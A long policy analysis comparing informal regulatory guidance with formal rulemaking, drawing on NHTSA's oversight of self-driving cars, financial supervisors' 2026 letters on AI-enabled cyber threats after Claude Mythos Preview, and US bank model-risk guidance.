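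In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber published its first safety assessment that November. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, completed its inquiry a year later. By then 16 developers had published assessments, while more than 80 companies were testing automated vehicles in the United States. The board recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them.

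Four out of five companies did not supply the assessment NHTSA had asked for, so the agency could not use the assessments to understand the industry. Publishing one did not prove that a company was safe, because NHTSA neither approved the assessments nor set a standard they had to meet. Some companies that did not publish one may have had good safety programmes.

The failure of the assessments does not disprove Wu's theory, because the 2017 guidance contained no threat and so falls outside Wu's definition. A firmer warning might have produced more assessments. Brito's fear of coercion does not describe this episode, since most companies declined to produce an assessment. The outcome fits Cortez's concern about weak policies better, because the department kept the voluntary approach after a fatal crash and after the safety board had asked for something stronger.

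### The crash-reporting order of 2021

In December 2020 NHTSA asked for public comments on a possible framework of safety rules for automated driving. It did not follow this with a binding safety standard. Its next major step, on 29 June 2021, was to order more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. With driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must keep watching the road. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them and could be fined daily if they did not.

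NHTSA issued the order under its existing power to demand information from companies it regulates, so it did not have to go through notice and comment first. In June 2022 it published the first results, which covered a little over ten months and included 130 crashes involving automated driving systems and 392 involving driver assistance. These figures cannot be used to rank companies by safety, because they do not show how far each company's cars had travelled, and some cars record crashes better than others. But they gave the public and the regulator information that five years of voluntary guidance had not provided.

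NHTSA also enforced the order. In October 2023 a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the agency left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million and submit to closer oversight.

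The order weakens Wu's claim that an agency facing uncertainty must choose between a lasting rule, a threat and doing nothing. NHTSA used a binding order to gather facts, much as Brito had suggested agencies could. It could require companies to report crashes without knowing what a safe self-driving car looked like. The order was also easy to change. NHTSA amended it several times, and in June 2025 gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes. But such an order depends on a legal power to demand information, which not every regulator has over AI companies.

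### Safety standards in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed another voluntary scheme, a national programme in which developers would share more safety information and submit to closer oversight. In April, under the second Trump administration, the Department of Transportation announced a new framework for automated vehicles, and in September it announced plans to change several rules written for cars with human drivers.

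By the summer of 2026, the agency was responding to repeated failures by self-driving cars. Waymo, the largest US operator of paid robotaxi rides, had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

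On 8 July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. He called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" (Shepardson, 2026, *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says*). This letter is much closer to Wu's idea of a threat than the 2017 guidance was, because it describes specific behaviour as unacceptable and NHTSA can order recalls. Morrison also planned meetings with developers. If they fix the problem quickly, the letter will be better evidence for Wu's argument than anything earlier in the history of self-driving cars.

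The agency is now preparing binding standards as well. Morrison said in an interview carried by Claims Journal that NHTSA would first seek comments on which driving skills an automated vehicle should have and how to test them. It wants to complete the requirements before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. The US Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in a strategy of 3 September 2026, announced in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. If NHTSA meets its deadline, those standards could arrive more than 12 years after the first federal guidance.

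Inaction under the Biden administration, which the department blames for the delay, explains only part of it, because the Obama administration began the voluntary approach and the first Trump administration continued it. Cortez has the stronger case overall, because informal policy lasted through three administrations and the agency moved towards standards for driving behaviour only after a series of public failures. No one can know whether an earlier standard would have prevented those failures. A standard written in 2016 might have tested the wrong skills or kept out designs that later proved safe.

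Existing car rules show why Wu was wary of making rules too early. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. The requirement made sense when every car had a human driver, but it is now an obstacle to vehicles such as Tesla's Cybercab, which the company wants to sell without pedals or a steering wheel. Morrison proposes to keep the performance requirements for driverless cars and remove the design requirements.

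## How did financial supervisors use letters to respond to frontier AI in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. Over the next four months, authorities in Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union used letters and public statements that relied on existing law to tell banks and other financial firms how to respond. The announcement gave financial supervisors a clearer starting point than regulators of medical software and self-driving cars had. Those technologies developed over many years, so it is hard to name a date by which their regulators should have acted.

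### Why Mythos alarmed supervisors

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider break in. Such a mistake is called a zero-day vulnerability if the software's maker does not yet know about it, and an exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of it. Anthropic found in testing that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Many of the mistakes were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

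Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It planned to share the model with more than 40 cybersecurity organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Supervisors were therefore reacting to a model that most criminals could not use, but they assumed that other models would catch up. The British authorities expected the risks to grow as more advanced models became available, and the European Central Bank described a long-term shift that did not depend on any single tool.

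The danger for banks comes mostly from the time they need to repair their software. A bank that installs security updates once a month will usually be protected in time if attackers need several weeks to turn a newly discovered vulnerability into a working attack. But if an AI model can do that work in an afternoon, the bank is exposed for most of the month. It can't install every update immediately, because an untested update might stop its payment system from working. The makers of some of its oldest systems may no longer supply updates at all.

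ASIC, the Australian conduct regulator, warned that AI now makes it easier for attackers to combine several weaknesses that would each be fairly harmless alone. Banks also buy software from many of the same suppliers, so one vulnerability could expose a large part of the industry.

### Two letters in Australia

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's Mythos announcement, the Australian prudential regulator, APRA, wrote to all the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. Most of the letter covers APRA's late-2025 review of selected large firms, and only one paragraph discusses the cyber threat from models such as Mythos, so APRA would probably have sent much of the same advice without the announcement.

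The review had found that firms were adopting AI faster than they were learning to control it. Many boards lacked the technical knowledge to question their managers about AI and relied too heavily on summaries from suppliers. Some firms depended on one supplier for several uses of AI, and few had tested a plan for replacing it. Systems that control who can use a bank's computers had not adapted to AI agents, which need access of their own. Many firms also told staff not to use unapproved AI tools but had installed nothing to block them.

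APRA responded with a long list of expectations. It wanted firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses, map their AI suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers, involve people in high-risk decisions, and have a fallback if AI failed in a critical operation. On cyber security, it asked for quick software updates, tighter control of powerful user accounts, and thorough testing of code written by AI.

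The letter set no deadline, but APRA warned that it would take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement action where appropriate, against firms that failed to control AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. That warning brings the letter close to a threat in Wu's sense. APRA based the letter on its existing standards without naming any of them, so each firm must work out which expectations restate a binding duty. The two most relevant standards are CPS 230, on operational risk, and CPS 234, on information security. A bank with no tested plan for replacing its main AI supplier, for example, might be in breach of CPS 230 or might only have fallen short of what APRA would like.

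ASIC (2026) followed with an open letter to financial services licensees and market participants on 8 May, 31 days after the announcement. *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Mallesons, describes the two letters as "twin calls to action", but APRA's was mainly about firms' own use of AI, while ASIC's was almost entirely about attackers' use of it.

ASIC listed 12 steps, most of them ordinary good practice in cyber security. It told firms to identify their most important systems, disconnect from the internet anything that does not need to be exposed to it, review who has access, install updates promptly and rehearse their response to an attack. ASIC recognised that daily updates could make testing difficult and asked firms to review how they would manage this. It also suggested using AI for defence. ASIC told firms that these were "not new expectations"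 and gave no date for completing the steps.

ASIC's letter relied on the general obligations that come with a licence. ASIC had recently brought a case under the same obligations against the investment firm FIIG Securities, and the court ordered the firm to pay A$2.5 million over failures in its cyber security. *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) connects the letter to that case. The judgment gave Australian firms a reason not to ignore the letter. The FTC lacked this advantage in its cases against debt-settlement companies.

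ASIC used stronger wording in its media release than in the letter. In the letter, ASIC's commissioner Simone Constant wrote "please ensure this letter is tabled" at the firm's main board and risk committees. In the accompanying media release, ASIC announced that firms "are required" to table it. Neither document cites a law that requires this. Most firms would probably have put the letter before their boards anyway, but a cautious compliance officer would have had to assume that the stronger wording applied.

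Australian roundtables and a paper followed on 27 August, 142 days after the Mythos announcement.

### The British joint statement

The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury published a joint statement on 15 May, 38 days after the announcement. They addressed it to regulated firms and financial market infrastructures, such as payment systems and clearing houses. They judged that current frontier models already had greater cyber abilities than a skilled human practitioner and worked faster, at larger scale and for less money.

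The authorities asked firms to act in five areas: governance, finding and fixing vulnerabilities, suppliers, protection, and recovery. They said boards should understand the threat well enough to decide how much to spend on it, including on systems that their makers no longer support. Firms should be able to fix many vulnerabilities at once, using automation where appropriate, while managing the risk that a hurried fix will itself cause disruption. The authorities also suggested that firms check whether they had suitable insurance.

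The statement was based on British operational resilience rules, which require firms to keep their important services running through severe disruption. It set no deadline. In a footnote, the authorities said they were bringing existing messages together and did not intend to introduce new expectations. They referred firms to the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a group of industry and public bodies, which issued more detailed guidance on frontier AI in June.

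The British statement and ASIC's letter repeated earlier requests, which is partly why the authorities could write them so quickly. A firm that already followed the rules therefore learned little about its duties from either document, but it did learn that the authorities now considered the threat urgent and would probably ask about it.

### The European Central Bank's letter

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, took longer to send a letter and asked for more. By 29 May it was already urging banks to fix technology problems faster, as Pape reported in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (2026). Its formal letter came on 7 July, 91 days after the Mythos announcement, so banks knew about the ECB's concern at least five weeks before the letter arrived.

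Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, addressed the letter to the chief executive of each bank. Pape reported in *ECB tells banks* (2026) that the recipients included the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman, Citi and Morgan Stanley. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the ECB asked each bank to assess the threat without delay and to submit an action plan by 31 October, 116 days after the letter. The plan had to describe concrete measures and state who was responsible, what resources they would have and when they would finish.

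An annex set out six areas that each plan should cover:

- Protecting the systems that outsiders can reach, such as servers connected to the internet.
- Finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster and in larger numbers.
- Monitoring networks more closely for signs of an attack.
- Reviewing budgets, staffing, training and suppliers.
- Replacing outdated technology and adding further layers of defence.
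- Preparing to recover from attacks and sharing information about them.

The first four headings were for the short term and the last two would take longer. Under each heading, the ECB offered specific actions "for consideration", which left the choice of measures to the bank. For example, a bank with an old payment system might propose to replace it in 2028 and isolate it from the rest of the network until then. The ECB's annex allows for such extra protection where replacement is not feasible. The bank would still have to defend its choice, and its supervisors could ask why replacement would take two years.

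Those supervisors belong to a joint supervisory team, a group of ECB and national staff assigned to one bank. Buch wrote that each team would discuss the plan with its bank and monitor progress. The ECB would also compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. This comparison could be valuable because a bank may know how long it takes to install an urgent update but not how long its competitors take.

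The ECB also told banks to deal with unresolved findings from earlier inspections, targeted reviews and its 2024 test of cyber resilience, rather than relying on the new plans alone. This may be the most useful request in the letter. Supervisors had already identified those weaknesses at individual banks, so they can check whether a bank has fixed a specific problem much more easily than whether it has kept a promise to strengthen monitoring.

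In return, the ECB moved the deadline for its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider, case by case, changes to inspections and other repair work that would occupy the same technology staff. Few other authorities acknowledged so directly in their requests that a bank's security staff have limited time. However, the later deadline means that the ECB will have to assess the plans without the fresh answers the questionnaire would have provided in the autumn.

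The duties underlying the letter come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation of December 2022 that requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, handle incidents and control the risks from technology suppliers. Buch described the action plan as "in line with" these requirements but cited no article that obliges a bank to submit one. Some of the wording is also mild. The ECB is "calling on" banks to prepare plans, which "should" reach the supervisory team by the deadline.

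Outsiders read the ECB's letter as more than a suggestion. The law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* calls it a "material escalation" of what the ECB expects, and American Banker's summary of Pape's July article calls it an order. In practice, they were right. The ECB has a separate legal power to demand information from banks, which it did not invoke in the letter but could have used against a bank that refused. A bank also has to deal with the same supervisory team on many other matters, so it would gain little by arguing that the October deadline was not binding.

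### Warnings and advice for the rest of the EU

On the day the ECB sent its letter, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published a warning that it had adopted on 25 June. The ESRB monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole and does not supervise individual firms. It was concerned that attacks lasting several days or hitting several institutions at once could damage the wider economy. One bank's action plan can only partly address this risk, because even a bank with excellent defences may depend on a payment system or software supplier that has failed.

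The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the national supervisors of banking, insurance and securities markets, issued a statement on 31 July, 115 days after the Mythos announcement. Their statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026), covers many more firms than the ECB's letter, including small ones. The ESAs encourage firms to improve how they prevent, detect and manage attacks, in proportion to their size and risks. They also want to keep national supervisors from asking firms for very different things.

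Its annex gives examples of suitable measures, from basic security updates to AI systems that search for vulnerabilities continuously. The ESAs said that the annex adds no requirements and is not a complete checklist. They set no deadline for firms. Like the ECB, they relied on DORA, and cited its article on proportionality to explain why one approach would not suit every firm.

The most distinctive part of the statement concerns technology suppliers. DORA lets the ESAs oversee suppliers they have designated as critical to the financial system. The ESAs had already asked relevant suppliers how they were handling the new threat, and planned to cover it in their 2027 examinations. About 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks involved an outside provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). APRA also planned to engage with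 AI suppliers as part of its supervision, while ASIC, in its letter, only asked firms to manage the risks from their suppliers.

Financial supervisors relied heavily on advice from cyber security agencies, which do not supervise banks. Buch's letter cites an advisory from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and Canadian government guidance, both on frontier AI. APRA and ASIC referred firms to the Australian Signals Directorate, and the British authorities referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre. This let supervisors write quickly without becoming experts on the newest attacks. The cyber agencies can also update their technical advice while the supervisors' letters stay the same.

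The table compares the five documents that supervisors and other financial authorities addressed to firms.

| Document | Days after 7 April | Recipients | Main request | Deadline | Underlying duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian prudential regulator's letter, 30 April | 23 | All firms it supervises | Improve control of AI and cyber security | None | Prudential standards, chiefly CPS 230 and CPS 234 |
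| Australian conduct regulator's letter, 8 May | 31 | Licence holders and market participants | Take 12 steps and put the letter before the board | None | General licence duties |
| British joint statement, 15 May | 38 | Regulated firms and market infrastructures | Prepare in five areas | None | Operational resilience rules |
| ECB letter, 7 July | 91 | Largest euro-area banks | Submit an action plan | 31 October | DORA |
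| ESAs' statement, 31 July | 115 | Financial firms across the EU | Consider measures against AI-assisted attacks | None | DORA |

The supervisors that responded fastest asked the least of firms. The three responses issued within 38 days included no request for a written reply, while the only one with a firm deadline took three months. That may be partly because it took time to design a request that every large euro-area bank could answer and supervisors could check. But this comparison covers only a handful of authorities, and the ECB had already begun to press its banks in May.

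### Private questions in the autumn

Besides sending public letters, supervisors were by October asking banks more detailed questions in private, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that the ECB and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Both were concerned that AI could disrupt financial markets sooner than they had feared. An executive at a large European bank worried that AI could cause major damage within six months.

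Three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, also asked banks how they used advanced models. They asked whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. According to Pape, US regulators had still set no formal expectations about AI and cyber risk as of May. American banks therefore had to infer from these questions what their supervisors wanted, with less public guidance than their European competitors had.

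By then supervisors had real incidents to consider. Anand and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which believed that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to attack South Korean banks. They also mention a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents. Because CrowdStrike named tools other than Mythos, the attack on the banks supports the supervisors' decision in the spring to warn about frontier AI in general rather than Mythos alone.

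The move from recovery in general to recovery plans suggests that supervisors' priorities were still changing. Buch's letter had listed recovery among the longer-term measures, after faster updates and better monitoring. Supervisors can adapt their discussions with banks to such a change within days. But only the bank in the meeting learns exactly what its supervisors asked, and the public knows about these conversations mainly because a few people anonymously described them to journalists.

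### Results by December 2026

The best evidence of a response to any of the letters is that euro-area banks sent in action plans. The ECB explained in its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, that it was assessing the plans and would share examples of good practice. It did not say how many plans it had received or describe any weaknesses in them. The assessment was still under way in December, EconoTimes reported.

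A plan is evidence that a bank has prepared a document, and perhaps that its managers have discussed the threat. The bank becomes safer only if it carries out the measures and they work against attackers whose tools are also improving. Some plans may describe projects that the bank had paid for before July, while others may have led a board to approve spending it would otherwise have refused. The ECB's staff can look for such differences, but outsiders cannot, because the plans are confidential.

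The ECB's annual review of banks found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Walker's article appeared on 20 November, less than three weeks after the deadline for the plans, so the scores describe the problem the letter was meant to address and can't show whether it helped. They may be more useful as a baseline for the next annual review, provided the ECB doesn't change how strictly it marks banks.

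At least one large bank appears to have changed its priorities. In early December, EconoTimes reported that HSBC was postponing non-mandatory system changes to concentrate on cyber security, which presumably delayed improvements the bank wanted. But HSBC was responding to warnings about AI and future threats to encryption, and these could have come from many sources besides supervisors. Banks also have their own financial reasons to prevent attacks.

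The letters' effect is hard to measure for the same reason. Banks received them when Mythos was in the news and cyber agencies were publishing their own warnings, so a bank that improved its defences in 2026 might have done so without a letter. Comparing European banks with American ones would help only a little, because the largest American banks have European units that received the ECB's letter, and improvements there could spread through the whole company.

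There is even less evidence for Australia and the United Kingdom, where authorities asked firms to act but not to report back by a set date, so there are no submissions to count. ASIC, the Australian regulator, expected boards to have evidence that their firms' defences worked, such as test results and audit findings. It could ask for that evidence in a later examination or cite the lack of it in an enforcement case.

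Better measures would include how long banks take to install urgent updates, how many unsupported systems they still run, and how many old inspection findings remain open. A supervisor could also repeat the 2024 test of cyber resilience. Counting successful attacks would be less informative, because attacks could become more frequent even while defences improve. Buch had already asked banks to review the measures and limits they use to control risk, including those for more frequent updates. If banks report such figures consistently, the ECB could begin to see real changes when it collects the postponed questionnaire in February 2027.

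## Is guidance faster than rulemaking?

Financial authorities sent firms their advice on frontier AI between 23 and 115 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and a US agency would struggle to complete a rule in that time. Speed also depends on how quickly an authority revises its advice when the facts change, and how quickly firms act on it. Guidance usually reaches firms sooner than a rule would, but its record on revision is much worse, and how quickly firms act depends mostly on the work involved.

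### How long US rules take

In a 2009 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced the history of 16 rules. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Officials blamed the complexity of the subjects, changing priorities, and the number of reviews inside and outside their agencies. In 2012, the GAO found that the 58 significant standards issued by OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average.

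Scholars disagree about how much of this delay comes from procedure. The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that rulemaking had become "ossified" because courts wanted fuller justifications and presidents and Congress wanted more analysis. He said agencies responded by making fewer rules and turning to guidance. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this idea on Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and concluded in 2012 that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was mixed and relatively weak. Richard Pierce, another law professor, replied that ossification was real and that a study of mostly routine rules would miss it.

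They could all be partly right, because they covered different kinds of rules. The Interior Department sets hunting seasons for migratory birds by rule every year, and a rule on AI in lending is unlikely to go as smoothly. The GAO's four-year figure is probably the better guide to a contested rule on AI, though it comes from only 16 rules, which the GAO did not choose to represent all rulemaking.

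But notice and comment doesn't have to take four years. The OCC and the FDIC proposed their rule on examiners' findings in October 2025 and completed it about ten months later, in August 2026. Both the agencies' leaders and the banks wanted the rule. If an agency can finish the procedure in ten months when it is determined to, much of the time in slower cases must come from disagreement, analysis and low priority.

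Those obstacles can delay guidance too. The FDA took almost six years after Congress changed the law to finish its guidance on software that advises doctors. Comparing the 2026 letters with the GAO's rules exaggerates the advantage of guidance, because the letters responded to an emergency and mostly repeated existing advice. The comparison also leaves out the early notice firms get from a proposed rule. They can see roughly what the agency wants, often many months before they have to comply, although the agency may still change its mind.

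### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Union chose binding law for AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties take effect in stages. The table includes two later dates that the Commission proposed in November 2025 for "high-risk" uses, which the Act regulates most heavily. These uses include deciding who gets a loan, so the delay matters to banks.

| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
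|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin | 3 years 9 months |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties; original date for most high-risk uses | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Latest date the Commission proposed for uses such as lending and hiring | 6 years 7 months |
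| August 2028 | Latest date the Commission proposed for AI built into regulated products | 7 years 3 months |

The technology changed while the legislators were working. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the time negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, they had added duties for developers of such models. The slow procedure had one benefit, because if the EU had passed the original text within a year, it would have had to start amending the law almost immediately.

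The Commission wanted to postpone the high-risk duties largely because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Laws like this require more work after they pass, and informal documents can delay that work. For example, the Act called for a code of practice for general-purpose models by 2 May 2025. The code was voluntary, but it still came out more than two months late, on 10 July, leaving developers just over three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

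### Fifteen years of guidance on bank models

Banks use quantitative models to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default. On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on the risk that these models are wrong or that banks misuse them. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. SR 11-7 had been in place for just over 15 years, longer than the slowest rule in the GAO's sample took to make.

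The FDIC adopted the guidance in June 2017, more than six years after the other two agencies, even though it made only technical changes, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Meanwhile, the agencies supplemented the original text with other documents, including a booklet for examiners and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. In 2025 the OCC had to explain that small community banks did not need to validate their models every year, although no formal procedure had stopped it from saying so years earlier. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes this explanation as a correction of earlier misreadings and the first step in a wider review.

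The fifteen years between the 2011 guidance and SR 26-2 did less damage than they might have, because much of the advice was still sound. In SR 26-2 the agencies kept the central idea of "effective challenge", which is that knowledgeable people who are independent enough to be objective should criticise a model and have the standing to get it changed. They also still advise banks to check a model's design, compare its predictions with outcomes and keep monitoring it. If a model predicts that 2% of a bank's car loans will default and 4% do, the bank should find out why and perhaps recalibrate the model, just as it should have in 2011.

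The revision changed how widely and how strictly banks should apply these ideas. The Federal Reserve and other regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. A bank should judge a model's importance by its purpose and how much business depends on it. For a model of little importance, the bank may only need to record that it exists and watch for changes. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank takes extra care, such as by limiting how staff use the model.

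But the agencies left out generative and agentic AI, the technology that had changed most, because they considered it "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a machine-learning model that scores borrowers, but not a chatbot that answers their questions or an agent that negotiates repayments with them.

In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, published in American Banker, Chris Stanley (2026) defended a version of this choice. Stanley took the exclusion as a sign that the technology was moving too quickly for definitive guidance to be practical, and argued that banks still had to face the risks. That is a fair reading of the banks' duties, but the explanation for the exclusion is awkward for the case for informal guidance, which is usually preferred to rules because it can keep up with fast-moving technology. Here three agencies were already revising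 flexible guidance, and they gave the speed of change as their reason for leaving AI out.

The agencies may still have been right to wait. If they had written detailed advice about the AI systems of early 2026 and left it unchanged for another 15 years, banks would have been stuck with something like the FDA's 1989 software draft. But the agencies had already had a long time to prepare. In March 2021 five federal regulators asked financial institutions how they used AI and machine learning, as ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported. They also asked whether any clarification would help and allowed 60 days for comments, according to the CFPB's *Agencies seek wide range of views*. Respondents could not yet tell them much about generative AI, since ChatGPT was released more than a year later.

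In April 2026 the OCC said the agencies planned another request for information "in the near future", this time covering generative and agentic AI. The request does not appear to have come out by early December, more than seven months later. If the agencies again allow 60 days for comments and then need time to read them and write a draft, banks are unlikely to see joint federal guidance on generative AI until well into 2027.

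### New instructions for examiners

State and federal supervisors filled part of this gap in the autumn by writing materials for their own examiners. On 16 September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the national organisation of state financial regulators, released a framework for assessing AI at state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial companies, according to the CSBS release carried by Targeted News Service. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that the framework gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and tiers for sorting uses of AI by risk. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) noted that it includes the generative systems that the federal agencies had excluded.

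The states supervise 79% of US banks by number, according to CSBS, but most of the very largest have national charters and answer to the OCC. State-chartered banks normally have a federal supervisor as well, so one could face a state examiner with a prepared list of questions about its chatbot and, a few months later, a federal examiner whose guidance on models excludes chatbots. Eight days after the states published their framework, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to go in the opposite direction.

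The OCC changed course on 4 November, when it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order published in the Federal Register on 2 October. It uses the term for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, as well as for their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A bank's fraud-detection software can therefore count as super intelligence, although the term suggests machines far more capable than people.

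The OCC aimed the framework mainly at generative and agentic systems, which it had helped to exclude in April because they were novel and evolving rapidly. In the framework, less than seven months later, it described them in almost the same way but treated their novelty and rapid change as a reason to give advice in a "living document" that it intends to update regularly.

The OCC's framework has 16 components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what examiners may look for. Before deploying an agent, a bank may write down the agent's purpose, which data and systems it can reach, what it may do, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The OCC distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who watches the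 system and can step in. The bank can choose between them based on how much harm a mistake could do, whether the bank could undo it and how many actions the system takes.

A bank might use one agent to draft replies to customers and another to send payments. If an employee reads every draft before it goes out, a bad one does little harm. A mistaken payment may be hard to recover, so the bank might require approval for large payments and put a low limit on the rest. These controls would make sense even if the payment agent were the simpler program. The OCC similarly considers a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions potentially riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

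Sorting systems by their consequences should also help the framework last, because the consequences of a wrong payment change much more slowly than model designs do. A supervisor that sorted systems by size or technical design would have to revise its categories whenever developers found a new way to build models.

The OCC says the framework creates no expectations for banks and that they are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). In that narrow sense, federal regulators had still not issued banks dedicated model guidance on generative AI. But banks can read the framework too, and Morrison Foerster told clients that it offered insight into what examiners might consider.

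How fast these documents were depends on the starting date. The states needed five months after the federal agencies excluded generative AI, and the OCC needed less than seven. But counted from November 2022, when banks could have started experimenting with ChatGPT, the state framework took three years and nine months and the OCC's took almost four years, about as long as the GAO's average for a rule. That starting date is a little harsh, because AI agents came into wide use later. Still, the comparison suggests that supervisors spent far more time deciding to write guidance than they could have saved by avoiding notice and comment.

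The OCC also disclosed that it had prepared the framework with AI and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it. AI might speed up the drafting of rules as well as guidance, but it would do less to shorten the time outsiders need to read a proposal and object to it.

### An illustration: how long does advice stay current?

This example uses invented numbers to show how the three kinds of speed interact. Suppose the facts about an AI risk change completely every 12 months, making advice based on the old facts useless, and an authority starts work on the first day of one such period. A letter issued after three months is current for the remaining nine. A rule that takes 11 months is current for one month, and a rule that takes four years is out of date before anyone has to follow it.

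Now imagine advice that stays correct for ten years. "Install security updates promptly" and "test that you can restore your systems after an attack" are good candidates. The same subtraction gives a very different result:

| Instrument | Time to issue | Months current if the facts last 12 months | Months current if the advice lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 3 months | 9 | 117 |
| Fast rule | 11 months | 1 | 109 |
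| Slow rule | 48 months | 0 | 72 |

For the long-lasting advice, the letter's head start over the fast rule is only eight months in ten years. A difference in how many firms comply could easily outweigh that. Suppose every firm follows the rule, and each month in which a firm follows current advice is worth the same. The fast rule does more good if fewer than 93% of firms follow the letter (109 divided by 117). Even the slow rule does more good if fewer than about 62% follow the letter. If the facts last only 12 months, the letter does more good than the fast rule if just over 11% of firms follow it.

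These figures leave out any harm that occurs while firms wait. If attackers are already breaking into banks, the first few months may matter more than the next few years, which favours the letter. An authority can also do both, sending a letter in the third month and completing a rule later.

Revising guidance matters as much as issuing it quickly. Suppose the facts still change every 12 months, and the authority issues its letter after three months but then leaves it unrevised for 15 years, as long as SR 11-7 stood. The advice is current for only nine months out of 180, or 5% of the time. An authority that made a new 11-month rule every year would do slightly better, at one month in 12, or about 8%. If the authority instead revised its letter within three months of every change, its advice would be current 75% of the time. Most of the letter's possible advantage therefore comes from regular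 revision, which the FDA and the bank regulators did badly.

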